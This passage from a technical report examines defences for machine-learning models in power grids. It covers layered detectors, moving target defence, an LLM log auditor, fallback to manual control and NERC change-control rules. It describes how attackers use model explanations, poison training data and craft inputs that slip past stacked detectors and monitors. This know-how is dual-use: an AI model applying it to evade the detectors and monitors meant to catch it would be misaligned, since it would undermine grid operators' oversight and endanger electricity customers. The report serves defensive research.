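This describes the model's calculation accurately, but both readings are false. The explanation could even make the forecast more convincing, because a sudden rise in demand is a sensible reason to expect more. Explanations are better at exposing a model that relies on something irrelevant, such as a detector that responds mainly to the number of network packets.

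An attacker can use the same numbers. Someone who can alter only one reading now knows to choose the latest, because it has three times as much effect as the one before it. Without them, an attacker facing a large neural network would need many trials to find the most influential of several hundred inputs.

*Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (Sánchez Collado, 2026) demonstrated such attacks in a realistic laboratory, on targets that included intrusion detectors and models that recognise disturbances in the power supply. Explanations helped to choose which inputs to alter, poison the training data more efficiently and copy a model more easily. Utilities may have to produce more explanations because the EU's AI Act emphasises transparency for high-risk systems. Auditors and suppliers, as well as operators, could then receive them, which would give an intruder more places to steal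 them from.

Withholding explanations from operators would be a poor solution because an attacker with a full copy of the model can calculate them anyway, so it only hinders attackers who know less. A utility could instead show detailed explanations only inside the control room and give outsiders a less precise version. It could also list the physical source of each influential reading, so that when one substation's latest reading accounts for most of a surprising forecast, the operator knows which substation to phone.

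## Do the layers still add up when the attacker knows about them?

An attacker who knows about several layers can often get past all of them, although each extra layer may weaken the attack. In image tests from 2017, fooling a model and three detectors at once required changes to the image only about 60% larger than fooling the model alone. In grid simulations from 2025, the defence caught more than 99% of attacks, but the simulated attacker had out-of-date knowledge of it. Nobody appears to have tested all four layers together against an attacker who adapts to them.

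### How the layers affect one another

The table lists the main ways one layer could strengthen or weaken another. "Shown" means an experiment has measured the effect, and "conjectured" means it is plausible but nobody seems to have measured it.

| Interaction | Effect on protection | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Physical laws and the residual test limit which false data can pass | Helps | Shown in grid simulations |
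| Detectors with similar training miss the same attacks | Hurts | Shown for images and network traffic, likely for grids |
| Cleaning removes evidence that a detector needs | Hurts | Conjectured |
| False alarms use up operators' attention | Hurts | Conjectured for attack detectors, though alarm fatigue itself is well known |
| Operators check less because software has checked first | Hurts | Shown in flight simulators, conjectured for grids |

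Physical limits help even when the attacker knows them. An attacker who understands power flow perfectly still cannot break the rule P12 + P23 = P13 in the three-bus grid without leaving a residual. Knowing how a learned detector works helps an attacker more, because no physical law fixes the boundary between what it accepts and what it flags.

Having to fool a learned detector as well as the residual test usually weakens an attack. On a simulated 14-bus grid, Chen and colleagues found that the larger the original error, the more the attacker had to distort or shrink it to hide it, and the more often their improved detectors caught the result.

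Cleaning can remove evidence of an attack even when it works as intended. When an attacker raises P12 alone from 0.3 to 0.6, the best-fitting flows are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.6. If a cleaning step replaced the readings with those flows, the data would obey the rule exactly and pass a later residual test that the raw readings would have failed. The cleaned data would still be false, since bus 2 would appear to draw 0.4 units instead of 0.1.

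### Three combined defences in 2017

Much of the doubt about layers comes from image experiments by He, Wei and colleagues (2017) in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. They attacked three combined defences, each time with full knowledge of the model and the defence:

- Feature squeezing compared the model's answers for the original picture, a copy with rounded colours and a smoothed copy.
- A general classifier worked with a group of specialists, each trained on types of picture that attacks often confuse. Disagreement among them was a sign of an attack.
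- Three detectors from unrelated research projects ran side by side, and one alarm was enough to reject a picture.

He and colleagues measured how much the attacker had to change each picture. Their measure is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Combined defence | Pictures | Change needed with no defence | With the strongest part alone | With the combination |
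|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | Colour photographs | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Specialists | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | Not reported | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | Colour photographs | 0.11 | Not reported | 0.18 |

The attacks on feature squeezing and the specialists succeeded on every picture tested. Feature squeezing had previously reached 99.74% accuracy against attacks not designed to evade it. The combinations made the attacker change the pictures more, but He and colleagues judged the changes still small, and imperceptible in the attack on the three detectors.

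Attackers needed to change colour photographs less to defeat the full feature-squeezing defence than to defeat colour rounding alone. An extra check should not make an attack easier, so the search against colour rounding probably missed smaller changes that would have worked. The figures are therefore upper limits on how much change an attacker needs, and a better search might lower them.

The three detectors added little partly because they shared weaknesses. Two were classifiers trained to recognise manipulated pictures, and the third measured whether a picture looked typical to the model. Attacks designed for either classifier also fooled the third detector more than 90% of the time, but attacks designed for the third detector fooled the classifiers only about 20% of the time. The third detector would therefore have added almost nothing to a system that already had one of the classifiers,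 though a system with only the third detector would have gained a lot from either classifier.

These results do not carry over directly to a power grid. An image attack succeeds if the model gives the wrong answer and the change stays small, whereas a grid attacker also needs false data that passes the residual test and causes harm. Having to make changes 60% larger could matter to an attacker who controls only a few meters. The small 2026 sensor simulation described earlier had a more encouraging result for two detectors, but its attacker could not see inside the second one, while He and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge.

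### Blind spots that detectors share

A vote among several models can do worse than the best of them. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) tested combinations of intrusion detectors on computer network traffic, including false traffic designed to fool other models. The combined detectors averaged 0.87 in balanced accuracy, a measure that gives attacks and normal traffic equal weight, but some of the single models scored higher.

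A group of detectors can do worse than its best member when the others share a weakness. Suppose one detector catches 95% of attacks and two others catch the same 80%. Under a majority vote, the two that always agree decide every case, so the group catches only 80%.

Detectors trained on the same corrupted archive could all accept the same false data. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) considers an attacker who slips attack data into records of normal operation, or alters stored readings, before training. The study uses clean data to set and test the detectors, which it acknowledges may be optimistic.

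A utility can look for weak points before an attack. Chowdhury, Li and Wang (2026), in *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis*, rank the inputs to a learned substitute for optimal power flow. Earlier rankings usually considered only how strongly each input affects the generator settings. Chowdhury and colleagues also consider how easily a detector would notice a change:

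vulnerability = influence on generator settings / influence on the detector

They calculate both influences with Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its inputs by averaging each input's effect over many combinations of the others. The detector is an autoencoder trained on normal demand. A demand reading with an influence of 10 on the generators and 10 on the detector scores 1. A reading with influences of 6 and 2 scores 3, so it is the better target despite its smaller effect on the generators.

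To test the ranking, Chowdhury and colleagues changed one input at a time and searched for the largest change that each of six detectors would miss. They then measured how far that change moved the generator settings. This gave a separate list of the most vulnerable inputs for each detector. The table shows how much of the top tenth of each list the two ranking methods identified.

| Grid | Number of inputs | Ranking by influence on generators alone | Ranking by influence and detectability |
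|---|---|---|---|
| 30 buses | 44 | 20–60% | 80% |
| 57 buses | 84 | 22–33% | 78–89% |
| 118 buses | 198 | 20–25% | 70–75% |

The results also suggest that the six detectors share blind spots. On the 118-bus grid, the top tenth contains 20 inputs, and the new ranking shared about 14 or 15 of them with each detector's list. Any two detectors' lists must therefore have roughly eight or more inputs in common, compared with about two if the lists were random. Some of this overlap arises because inputs with a strong effect on the generators rank high in all the lists. But ranking inputs by that effect alone identified only four or five of the 20, so it cannot explain most of the overlap.

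A utility could use the ranking to decide where to install a separate meter with its own communication route. The ranking is less informative about coordinated attacks, because the test changed only one input at a time and the attacker did not know which detector was in use. The test also measured changes in a model's proposed generator settings, not overloads on the grid.

### Moving target defence

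Moving target defence periodically changes the grid's settings or its detection models so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. That knowledge can make a large difference to detection. *Baiting AI* (Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues, 2026) found that learned detectors on a physical industrial test rig missed more attacks as the attacker's knowledge increased.

Chen and colleagues use a changing pool of detectors, which they build as follows:

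1. They train a base detector on 5,000 normal and 5,000 falsified sets of readings.
2. They make ten copies and randomly change each copy's weights by up to 10%.
3. They retrain every copy on false data of a different typical size, so that the copies develop different weaknesses.
4. They give some of the copies adversarial training as well.
5. The ten copies vote on each new set of readings, and the majority decides. A new pool replaces the old one at intervals.

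On the 14-bus grid, the pool with six of its ten copies adversarially trained caught 94.2% of the false data that the attacker had designed to fool the base detector.

**The second part of the defence changes the grid itself.** Devices attached to some power lines can adjust their reactance, which changes the physical rule that false readings must obey. Suppose operators raise the reactance of line 1–3 in the three-bus grid from 1 to 1.2. The flows must now satisfy

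P12 + P23 = 1.2 × P13

The old coordinated attack added 0.3 to both P23 and P13, so it now breaks the rule by 0.06. That leaves a residual of about 0.03, half the alarm threshold in the earlier example. With the same meter noise, the residual test would catch the attack about 8% of the time. Raising the reactance to 1.5 would increase the residual to about 0.07 and the detection rate to about 74%. But larger changes also move the grid further from its cheapest operating point.

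The next table shows the results for different combinations on the 14-bus grid.

| Defence | Attacks caught | Preparation time | Extra generation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten detectors, six with adversarial training | 94.2% | 64 minutes | None |
| Large reactance changes and the residual test | Over 99% | None | 1.6% |
| Large reactance changes and one retrained detector | Over 99% | 19 seconds | 1.6% |
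| Slightly smaller reactance changes and ten detectors | Over 99% | 18 minutes | 0.96% |
| Small reactance changes and ten detectors, one with adversarial training | Over 99% | 26 minutes | 0.1% |

For a utility that spends $1 billion a year on generation, the difference between 1.6% and 0.1% would be $15 million a year. These figures exclude the cost of buying and maintaining the devices, because Chen and colleagues assume the utility already has them.

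The small reactance changes are an unusually clear example of layers helping each other. With only the residual test, they caught 9% of the attacks. Combined with the pool, they caught more than 99%, with less adversarial training. The combined rate would have been about 94.7% if the two methods had missed attacks independently. A likely reason for the better result is that the new reactances leave small inconsistencies in the false data, which the residual test misses but the retrained detectors can detect.

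**However, the attacker in the combined test did not know the current settings.** They knew the earlier reactances and the earlier base detector, but not the new reactances or the ten new copies. The conventional defences in the same study caught none of the adversarial false data, but they faced attackers who knew their latest settings. The difference between 0% and 99% therefore reflects both a better defence and a less informed attacker.

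An intruder who stole the current pool could look for false data that fools most of its members. He and colleagues similarly fooled a general classifier and all the relevant specialists at once. Chen and colleagues did not test this attack on their pool. Their results support frequent changes as a defence against stolen plans and old copies of a detector, but an intruder with lasting access to the control centre could copy each new pool as it arrived.

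The defence works only if operators change the settings faster than an attacker can learn them. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that puts the necessary interval on the order of hours. Software can prepare the next pool while the current one is running, and a vote takes well under a millisecond. Their timings imply that preparing a pool for a 118-bus grid with the more realistic AC model takes about 94 minutes with one adversarially trained detector and almost three hours with six.

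Changing the reactances could also disrupt other layers, although nobody seems to have tested this. An anomaly detector trained on the old settings might start raising false alarms, and a certificate for a learned power flow model might no longer apply. The largest model described earlier takes 28 hours to train, so it could not be retrained in time if the grid changed every few hours.

Zografopoulos and colleagues call moving target defence a promising answer to adaptive attackers. Two contributors to their task force report also co-wrote the study by Chen and colleagues, so the report is not independent support for the results. All the tests used simulated grids. The researchers reported an accuracy above 99% on a mixture of normal readings and conventional false data, but no separate false alarm rate.

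### Detection, repair and auditing in one design

Shi and colleagues combine a detector, a repair step and human auditors in a defence for energy forecasting. They evaluated the detector and repair step on demand records from the United States, Romania and a group of individual electricity customers.

Six small models use different evidence, such as the time of day or how well the forecaster predicts the recent past from earlier readings. A coordinating model then accepts or rejects the input. The best version had an F1 score between 0.92 and 1.00 in every test, while other versions scored as low as 0.78. Half of the test samples contained attacks, which makes the F1 scores higher than they would be in normal operation.

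How the six outputs were combined made a large difference. A simple majority vote caught 86% of attacks and rejected 10.8% of normal inputs. The coordinator trained by reinforcement learning caught 96% and rejected 2.2%. An ordinary neural network in the same role caught 95% and rejected 3.4%, so most of the improvement did not depend on reinforcement learning.

When the detector rejects an input, the repair step looks for a similar period in the same customer's past data and uses it to decide how much rapid variation to remove. If it finds no good match, the system falls back on a simple forecast that assumes recent demand will continue. Repair reduced the error in the inputs by between 35% and 83%.

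Even the 83% reduction left a large error. Shi and colleagues divide the squared error by the natural variation in the clean data, so a score of 1 is as bad as replacing every reading with the clean average. In their most successful case, the score fell from 11.5 to 1.9. The score stayed above 1.5 in all six tests. Forecasts also improved, by 9% to 45% for one forecaster and 39% to 89% for another.

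Repair worked worst during rare events, when 9.7% of repaired inputs made the forecast noticeably worse, compared with 2.1% in ordinary conditions. During these events, the system found a good enough match to attempt a repair for only 55% of rejected inputs. Cleaning inputs can therefore damage a forecast, but these figures don't measure whether it hides evidence from another detector.

The design records a hash (a short code calculated from the received readings), the detector's decision and the details of the repair. An investigator could use the hash to check that a stored copy of the readings is unchanged, but not to recover lost readings, so a utility would also have to save the raw data.

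Missed attacks might also make later ones harder to detect, because the system adds each input it accepts to a "trusted context" that affects later decisions. False data in that context could make the next false reading look more normal. The study does not measure this effect.

Detection and repair took 7.95 milliseconds on average and 14.50 at most. Shi and colleagues adopt a time limit of 16 milliseconds, which must also cover sending the message, so the slowest case leaves only 1.5 milliseconds for that. The delay would not matter for an hourly demand forecast.

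They tested the auditor separately. It is a language-model assistant that reads device logs and reports suspected attacks to a person. On simulated logs covering 30 days, it found 14 of 18 attacks and raised five false alarms. It caught all seven attacks that sent harmful commands to equipment, but only two of the four that gradually altered measurements, the type closest to false data injection. Its instructions listed the four types of attack in the test and included labelled examples, an advantage that a real auditor might lack.

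Five false alarms in 30 days is about 61 a year, so someone would have to investigate more than one a week.

The study tested the forecasting defence and the auditor separately, on different data and against different attacks, so it cannot show whether the auditor would catch attacks that the forecasting defence missed. It also did not measure how well people checked the auditor's reports, although the design relies on people to make the final decision.

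Shi and colleagues assume that an attacker knows how the defence works but not its exact settings, yet the attacks they tested were not fully adaptive. One was designed only to mislead the forecaster, and the other used a program that generates realistic anomalies. Neither searched for inputs that would fool the detector and survive the repair step. The F1 scores are therefore evidence about attackers who ignore the defence, and an attacker who planned around it could do better.

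### Adding a person after the software

Automated checks can reduce the number of attacks that reach an operator but can also make the operator less likely to notice the rest. The 1999 flight experiment described earlier gives a rough idea of this trade-off.

Suppose that people, like the students, miss 3% of events without a computer and 41% of those a computer fails to flag, and that they respond to everything it does flag. The computer would then help them miss fewer events only if it missed less than about 7% of events itself, because 0.41 × 7.3% is about 3%. The ten detectors on the 300-bus grid missed the physics-constrained attack far more often than that.

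This calculation is only a warning, because the size of the effect in a control room is unknown. The students could see accurate gauges, while a grid operator may see readings that the attacker has falsified. An unaided operator would probably miss many more than 3% of such attacks, so a detector could help even with a higher miss rate.

A system can reduce false alarms for operators by repairing suspicious inputs automatically, as in the design by Shi and colleagues. But if it never reports the repairs to operators, they lose a clue that someone may be tampering with the data. A daily count of repaired readings from each substation would take little time to read and could reveal a pattern.

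### Conflicts between defences

Computer scientists have studied conflicts between defences more systematically outside power grids. In *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) tested a common rule of thumb that two defences are compatible if one acts on the training data and the other acts during training or on the finished model. The rule's predictions of which combinations would work had a balanced accuracy of only 40% for eight combinations from earlier research and 36% for 30 new ones.

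Their own method, Def\Con, scored 90% and 86%. It checks whether a later defence undoes a change made by an earlier one or blocks a weakness that the earlier one deliberately uses. For example, a company can hide an unusual pattern in its training data so that it can later prove that someone copied its model. Adversarial training may teach the model to ignore the pattern, which makes the proof fail.

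The four layers in a power grid also act at different stages, so the failure of the rule of thumb is a reason to test them together. Def\Con cannot replace that test because it covers defences such as adversarial training, ownership marks, privacy and fairness, but not anomaly detectors or human operators. It also looks for later defences that interfere with earlier ones, whereas the main worry about input cleaning is that it removes evidence that a later detector needs.

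*AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) provides software for measuring how a defence against one risk affects other risks. In one example, private training, which limits how much a model can learn from any single record, also protected a language model against poisoning. When the attacker poisoned 67 of about 67,000 training records, private training cut the attack's success rate from 98.9% to 2.0%. With 3,367 poisoned records, the attack still succeeded 98.6% of the time. Testing only one of these amounts would have overstated or understated the protection.

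Waheed and colleagues also found signs that adversarial training can make a model easier to copy. On one set of face images, a stolen copy matched 88% of the original model's answers when the original had no adversarial training, and almost 100% when it had the strongest version. The strongly trained model was also less accurate, and they say the effect needs further study. If grid models behave the same way, adversarial training could help a black-box attacker build a better substitute model. This is a conjecture, because none of the experiments used grid data.

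### The missing experiment

A direct test would compare every combination of the four layers against attacks designed for that combination. It could work as follows:

1. Researchers build a simulated grid in which learned models influence dispatch, so that false data can cause overloads and power cuts.
2. They prepare all 16 combinations of robust training, input cleaning, anomaly detection and human oversight, from none of the layers to all four.
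3. A separate team designs new attacks for each combination. It does this once with no knowledge of the defence, once with old settings and once with the current ones, which gives 48 cases.
4. Trained operators work in a control room simulator for the eight combinations that include them. Attacks come without warning, among quiet periods, storms and ordinary equipment faults.
5. The researchers record the megawatts above each line's limit, how long each overload lasts, and how much electricity customers do not receive. They also measure the cost of the defence when there is no attack, including false alarms and unnecessary power cuts.

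The value of a layer is the harm it prevents when the others are already present. If S is the set of layers in use and H(S) is the greatest harm that the attackers can cause, the value of adding layer i is

H(S) − H(S with i added)

Suppose attackers can cut off 400 megawatt-hours of supply with no defence, 300 with input cleaning alone and 200 with a detector alone. If they can cut off 190 with both, adding cleaning to the detector saves only 10 megawatt-hours. If they can cut off 220, cleaning has made the detector less effective, perhaps by removing evidence of the attack. Cleaning would have looked useful in either case if each defence had been tested separately.

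These comparisons are valid only if the attack team's search is good enough. For layers that only raise alarms, any attack that gets past three of them also gets past any two of the three. So if the team finds a more harmful attack against three detectors than against two of them, its search against the two was too weak. This check would have revealed the problem with the colour photographs in the 2017 experiments.

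An attack on operators is harder to calculate, because no formula predicts when they will phone a substation to check a reading. The attack team could instead study recordings of one group of crews, redesign its false data, and test it on new crews. The team might learn, for example, that operators rarely question a reading during a storm or when a familiar line is out for maintenance.

Testing all 24 cases with operators would take about 540 days of simulator time, assuming four attacks in each day-long session. Each case needs about 90 attacks to give the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference between a defence that misses 50% of attacks and one that misses 30%, which makes 2,160 attacks in total. More would be needed if attacks on the same crew give similar results.

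Researchers could shorten the study to about 90 days by testing the software-only combinations first and choosing four important cases for the operators. They could use existing training simulators and the AI4REALNET project's performance measures. Four attacks a day is still far more than a real control room would face, so the crews would probably be unusually alert. The results would then overstate how many attacks operators catch in ordinary work.

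## What limits the damage when every check fails?

Even if an attacker fools a learned model and everyone who checks it, several older protections can still limit the damage. Protective relays and conventional load shedding use local measurements, so false readings sent to the control centre do not directly affect them. Simulating the model's proposed action protects less than it seems to, because the simulation usually starts from the same false readings.

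### Limits on what a model may do

A utility can restrict a control agent's actions in advance. For example, it might let the agent switch only approved lines, or change a generator's output by at most 5% at a time. CISA and its partners recommend safe operating bounds for equipment. Where AI directly changes how equipment runs, they also suggest using thresholds or readings from another sensor to decide when to bring in a person, because problems can escalate before operators notice.

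False data cannot loosen a fixed limit, but the limit applies equally to good and bad actions. A line that is safe to open on most days may be essential on a hot afternoon. A limit on each step can also still allow a large change over time. An agent that raised a 100-megawatt generator's output by 5% every five minutes would reach almost 180 megawatts within an hour, so the utility needs to cap the total change as well.

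The other protections need measurements, and only some of them use the ones that reach the control centre.

| Protection | What it works from | Effect of false readings at the control centre |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits on actions | Lists and numbers chosen in advance | None |
| Simulation of each proposed action | Estimated state of the grid | May pass a dangerous action or block a safe one |
| Spare capacity for the loss of one element | Estimated state and earlier studies | Operators may overestimate the spare capacity |
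| Protective relays | Current and voltage at the equipment | None directly |
| Conventional automatic load shedding | Local frequency or voltage | None directly |

The last two can still be attacked. An intruder inside a substation might change a relay's settings or tamper with the instruments that supply its measurements.

### Checking one switching action

Suppose each line in the three-bus grid can carry 0.75 units of power, and bus 1 supplies 0.1 units to bus 2 and 0.7 to bus 3. False data has led a control agent to propose opening line 1–3. Line 1–2 would then carry all 0.8 units, about 7% above its limit.

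The attacker has lowered the readings for P23 and P13 by 0.15 each. The readings for P12, P23 and P13 are now 0.30, 0.05 and 0.35, which still satisfy P12 + P23 = P13, so bad data detection raises no alarm. Bus 3 appears to draw only 0.4 units. Before anyone opens the line, a power-flow program calculates the effect of opening it.

| Data in the simulation | Predicted flow on line 1–2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
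| Correct readings | 0.80 | The check blocks the action |
| The false readings | 0.65 | The check passes the action, and the line overloads |
| The false readings and a separate demand meter at bus 3 | Unclear, since the meter shows 0.7 and the readings imply 0.4 | An operator investigates |

A simulation with its own feed from SCADA will block the agent's action if the attacker alters only the copy of the data that goes to the agent. If the attacker alters the readings at the substation, the simulation receives the same false values as the agent.

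False data can also block a safe action. If bus 3 actually drew 0.5 units, opening line 1–3 would put only 0.6 on line 1–2. But if false readings showed bus 3 drawing 0.7, the check would block the opening, even if operators needed it to relieve a problem elsewhere.

A rule about the grid's layout would be harder to fool. With line 1–3 open, bus 3 depends on a single path, and losing either remaining line would cut it off. A rule against leaving any bus on a single path would block the action whatever the demand readings were, so the attacker would have to falsify the reported breaker positions to get around it. But the rule would also forbid some useful switching and maintenance.

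### Spare capacity, relays and load shedding

The margin that lets the grid survive the loss of any one element also protects against a control agent that wrongly opens one line, because this has much the same effect as losing the line in a storm. If the lines in the example could carry 0.85 units each, the agent's mistake would not overload anything.

However, the first mistake may leave no margin for a second, so a utility could allow the agent only one change between runs of contingency analysis. That would help only if the analysis used correct data. For the loss of line 1–3, contingency analysis does the same calculation as the check on the agent's action. The false readings would again give 0.65 instead of 0.80, and operators would believe they had a margin that did not exist.

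Relays do not depend on that estimate, but their main job is to protect equipment, and disconnecting an overloaded line shifts its power onto other lines. In August 2003, the loss of one line let the blackout spread across the region. That line had no short circuit, but according to the official investigation, its relay disconnected it because the heavy flow and low voltage resembled one.

Load shedding cuts off some customers to save the rest of the grid. When generation falls short of demand, the grid's frequency drops, and local devices disconnect blocks of customers at preset frequencies. An attacker would have to tamper with many of these devices to disable the scheme. But it doesn't respond to an overload on one line if generation still meets demand, and schemes that respond to low voltage also miss some problems.

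### Learning which customers to cut off

Conventional schemes choose in advance which customers to disconnect. That choice could be wrong in an instability attack, where an attacker uses a measurement from one part of the grid to manipulate equipment in another. The resulting feedback makes small oscillations grow until equipment starts to disconnect.

Tackett, Francis and colleagues simulated instability attacks on a 14-bus grid in *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids* (2025). In one example, two attacks manipulated bus 9, one using a measurement from bus 5 and the other using one from generator 3. Cutting off the customers at bus 6 stopped the first attack but made the second worse.

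They trained a model to make the choice, which works as follows:

1. An alarm program looks for growing oscillations in recent readings, using a method that some grids already use for natural oscillations.
2. The model takes ten seconds of readings from the whole grid.
3. For each group of customers, it predicts whether cutting them off would stop the attack.
4. An operator or another program chooses among the options that the model considers safe.

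The test contained 2,561 combinations of an attack and a group of customers, and cutting off the group would have worked in 599 of them. The model found 68% of these, and 95% of its recommendations were correct, compared with 23% for random choice. Because a wrong choice can make the attack worse, Tackett and colleagues set a strict threshold, even though it ruled out some workable options.

For some attacks, disconnecting just one group of customers would not have been enough. The model evaluates only one group at a time because disconnecting many at once could itself destabilise the grid.

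These results may be optimistic. Only about half of the possible combinations produced usable simulations. Tackett and colleagues do not say whether they kept all the samples from one attack together when they divided the data. If they did not, the training and test data could contain the same ten seconds of readings, paired with different groups of customers. They also give no false alarm rate for the alarm program, although a false alarm could black out customers unnecessarily. Tackett and colleagues are all affiliated with the company that makes the simulator.

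The learned version also gives up the main advantage of conventional load shedding, which is that it needs only local measurements. The model needs readings from the whole grid, more often than SCADA normally supplies them. Relays measure fast enough, but their data would still have to reach the model in time. Tackett and colleagues consider widespread falsification of sensors unlikely on a large grid, but they did not test how even one falsified sensor would affect the model's choice. They also assume that most breakers still respond to commands. A utility that adopted the model would therefore be wise to keep the conventional scheme as a backup.

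### Robustness and resilience on a 14-bus grid

When the grid survives an agent's bad decision, the agent may recover by itself or make more bad decisions. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* measures robustness and resilience separately. Robustness is how little an agent's performance drops when its inputs are wrong, and resilience is how well it recovers afterwards.

The agent in the study relieves overloaded lines by changing how they connect at substations. The researchers ran it 35 times under each condition, for up to 28 simulated days at a time, and altered only the data that it received. The simulator gives the agent a reward at each five-minute step. One measure of robustness is

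lost reward = ΣRᵤ − ΣRₚ

where Rᵤ is the reward at each step with correct inputs and Rₚ is the reward with altered ones. Others are the time until the grid fails, the number of decisions that change, and the reward per action, which falls if the agent makes unnecessary changes. The resilience measures include how long performance takes to reach its lowest point, how long it then takes to climb to its best later level, and the area between the two reward curves.

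The study used three kinds of altered data:

- Random errors imitated faulty meters. Each one set a reading to zero or multiplied it by a random factor, and lasted half an hour on average.
- A gradient attack changed readings at every step, by up to 10%, to make the agent's best action look less attractive. The researchers chose 10% because earlier work had found that state estimation misses changes up to that size.
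- A learned attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, chose when to act. It could replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number, or use changes of up to 10% to steer the agent towards a particular action.

| Measure | Random errors, 20% chance of a new one per step | Gradient attack | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the grid failed, compared with correct inputs | About 95% | Over 90% | Under 30% |
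| Decisions changed per 1,000 steps | 6 | 2 | 53 |
| Time for the reward to recover | 44 hours | 39 hours | 43 hours |
| Time for the grid's condition to recover | 28 hours | 38 hours | 88 hours |

The agent's total reward and reward per action also fell below 30% under the learned attacker. The attacker changed the agent's decision in only about 5% of steps, so its timing probably mattered more than how often it interfered.

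However, bad data detection would probably notice a reading that suddenly became zero or enormous. The study does not separate the damage caused by those changes from that caused by subtler ones. A careful attacker on a grid with working checks might therefore do less harm than these figures suggest.

The resilience results are harder to interpret. The reward took about as long to recover under the learned attacker as under random errors, even though the grid failed much sooner under the attacker. This is probably because recovery time can be measured only for drops in performance that the agent survived. The measure also treats recovery as complete at the best level reached after the drop, which may still be below normal. A utility that looked only at recovery time could therefore mistake a dangerous attack for a mild one.

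Recovery times also varied widely within a single run. The agent took about 20 steps (less than two hours) to return the grid to its normal condition after one large disturbance, but about 200 steps (almost 17 hours) after a smaller one. The researchers left for future work the question of what scores an agent should reach before a utility can use it.

### Falling back to conventional control

Operators don't have to wait 17 hours for an agent to recover if they can fall back to conventional automation or manual control. CISA and its partners recommend setting thresholds for the switch, such as when a model's output no longer meets performance or safety requirements, but they let each company choose the numbers.

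Several events could trigger the switch. The model might fail to answer in time, break an action limit, or make forecasts that turn out badly wrong. A detector might flag its inputs, or an operator might stop trusting it. A missing answer is the easiest to recognise, because detecting it takes only a timer. Forecast errors are less reliable evidence, since an attacker who falsifies both the forecaster's inputs and the later demand readings can make a bad forecast look accurate.

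The trigger also has to tolerate false alarms. If a utility switched the agent off at every alarm from the detector in the earlier calculation, it would do so 14 times a day even without an attack. It could instead first stop the agent from acting while operators review its recommendations, and switch it off only if the problem continues.

**A fallback works only if the utility keeps it ready.** The conventional software should run alongside the model and receive current readings, because a program started during an emergency may lack up-to-date information about the grid. Operators need recent practice at manual control and a way to operate the breakers without going through the model's computer. CISA and its partners recommend keeping a record of a known good state, so that staff can tell when to restore a system from backup. They also advise companies to negotiate with suppliers for the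 ability to disable AI features, and to ask whether a product can work without a constant internet connection.

Restoring the grid's earlier layout may not be safe. If an agent has rearranged several substations while demand was rising, reversing its changes could overload a line. Operators would need to simulate each step with data they trust.

The grid also needs enough spare capacity for manual control, which is slower. If the flow on a line is rising by 2 megawatts a minute, an agent that acts within a minute needs 2 megawatts of spare capacity, while operators who take 15 minutes need 30. A utility that reduced its spare capacity because the agent was fast could no longer rely on manual control.

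### How an attacker could gain from a fallback

An attacker who cannot control a model's output may still benefit from getting the model switched off. This is easier because the false data doesn't have to look normal. A few implausible readings might trigger the detector, and on a grid that had cut its margin to 2 megawatts, the switch to manual control could itself lead to an overload.

The conventional system may also be easier to fool. An attacker could first send noisy data that makes operators distrust and disconnect a learned detector, then send coordinated false data that only that detector might have caught.

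Repeated attacks could do harm without causing an overload. After ten unnecessary switches, managers might raise the threshold or tell staff to ignore the trigger, leaving the model in control during a serious attack. An electricity trader might also profit by forcing a switch to a forecast with predictable errors. None of the real incidents described earlier worked in either of these ways.

A utility can reduce what an attacker gains from forcing a fallback by switching off only the component in doubt and keeping the other checks running. It can also require a person to approve the model's return, so that an attacker cannot make the grid switch repeatedly between two control methods. Most importantly, it can set its margins to suit the fallback instead of the agent.

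### Keeping track of model updates

A utility also needs to know which version of a model it is running. A supplier can retrain a model and change its behaviour without changing the product's name. Test results, certificates and operators' experience from the old version may then no longer apply.

NERC's current standard, CIP-010-4, requires companies to keep a baseline record of the operating system, commercial or open-source software, custom software, open network ports and security patches on important grid computers. Companies must authorise any change to these items and update the record within 30 days. The list does not explicitly include a model's weights, although a company could treat the model file as custom software. Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy, argues in *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* that a supplier's update can alter a tool's behaviour without changing any item in the baseline.

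The replacement, CIP-010-5, no longer requires a baseline. The final draft, NERC's *Cyber Security — Configuration Change Management and Vulnerability Assessments* (2024), requires companies to authorise changes that alter the behaviour of technical security controls and to check that the controls still work. For the most critical systems, they must normally test such changes first. The standard's scope includes some automatic load shedding systems that can cut off 300 megawatts or more, so it could apply to one that uses machine learning.

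The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards, accepted the new version in March 2026 in its *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). Companies can adopt it early, but it becomes mandatory in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026).

A rule about behaviour suits learned models better than one based on a list of installed software, but this rule concerns security controls. Retraining could make a forecaster's predictions much worse without affecting any firewall or password rule. A learned attack detector is more likely to count as a security control, but it is still unclear whether retraining it would need authorisation. NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-010-5* (2024), which is not binding, excludes routine updates to the list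 of threats that anti-malware software recognises, because they do not change how the software works. Retraining is only weakly comparable, because it can also make a detector miss attacks that it used to catch, though a utility might argue that the two are similar.

Other standards in the same package contain an exception for equipment that cannot meet a requirement, such as a sealed "black box" device. FERC objected that companies could use the exception without telling anyone, and ordered NERC to write clear criteria for it and require companies to report using it. This could matter for equipment with a built-in model that the utility cannot inspect.

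CIP-010-5 also requires companies to verify the source of new software and check that nobody has altered it, where the supplier provides a way to do so. That helps against a tampered update, but not against a genuine one that makes the model worse.

Utilities can go beyond the standard by storing a hash of the model file to detect any change, and by running the old and new versions on the same past situations to see where their decisions differ. If a supplier runs the model on its own computers, the utility has no file to check and must rely on such comparisons.

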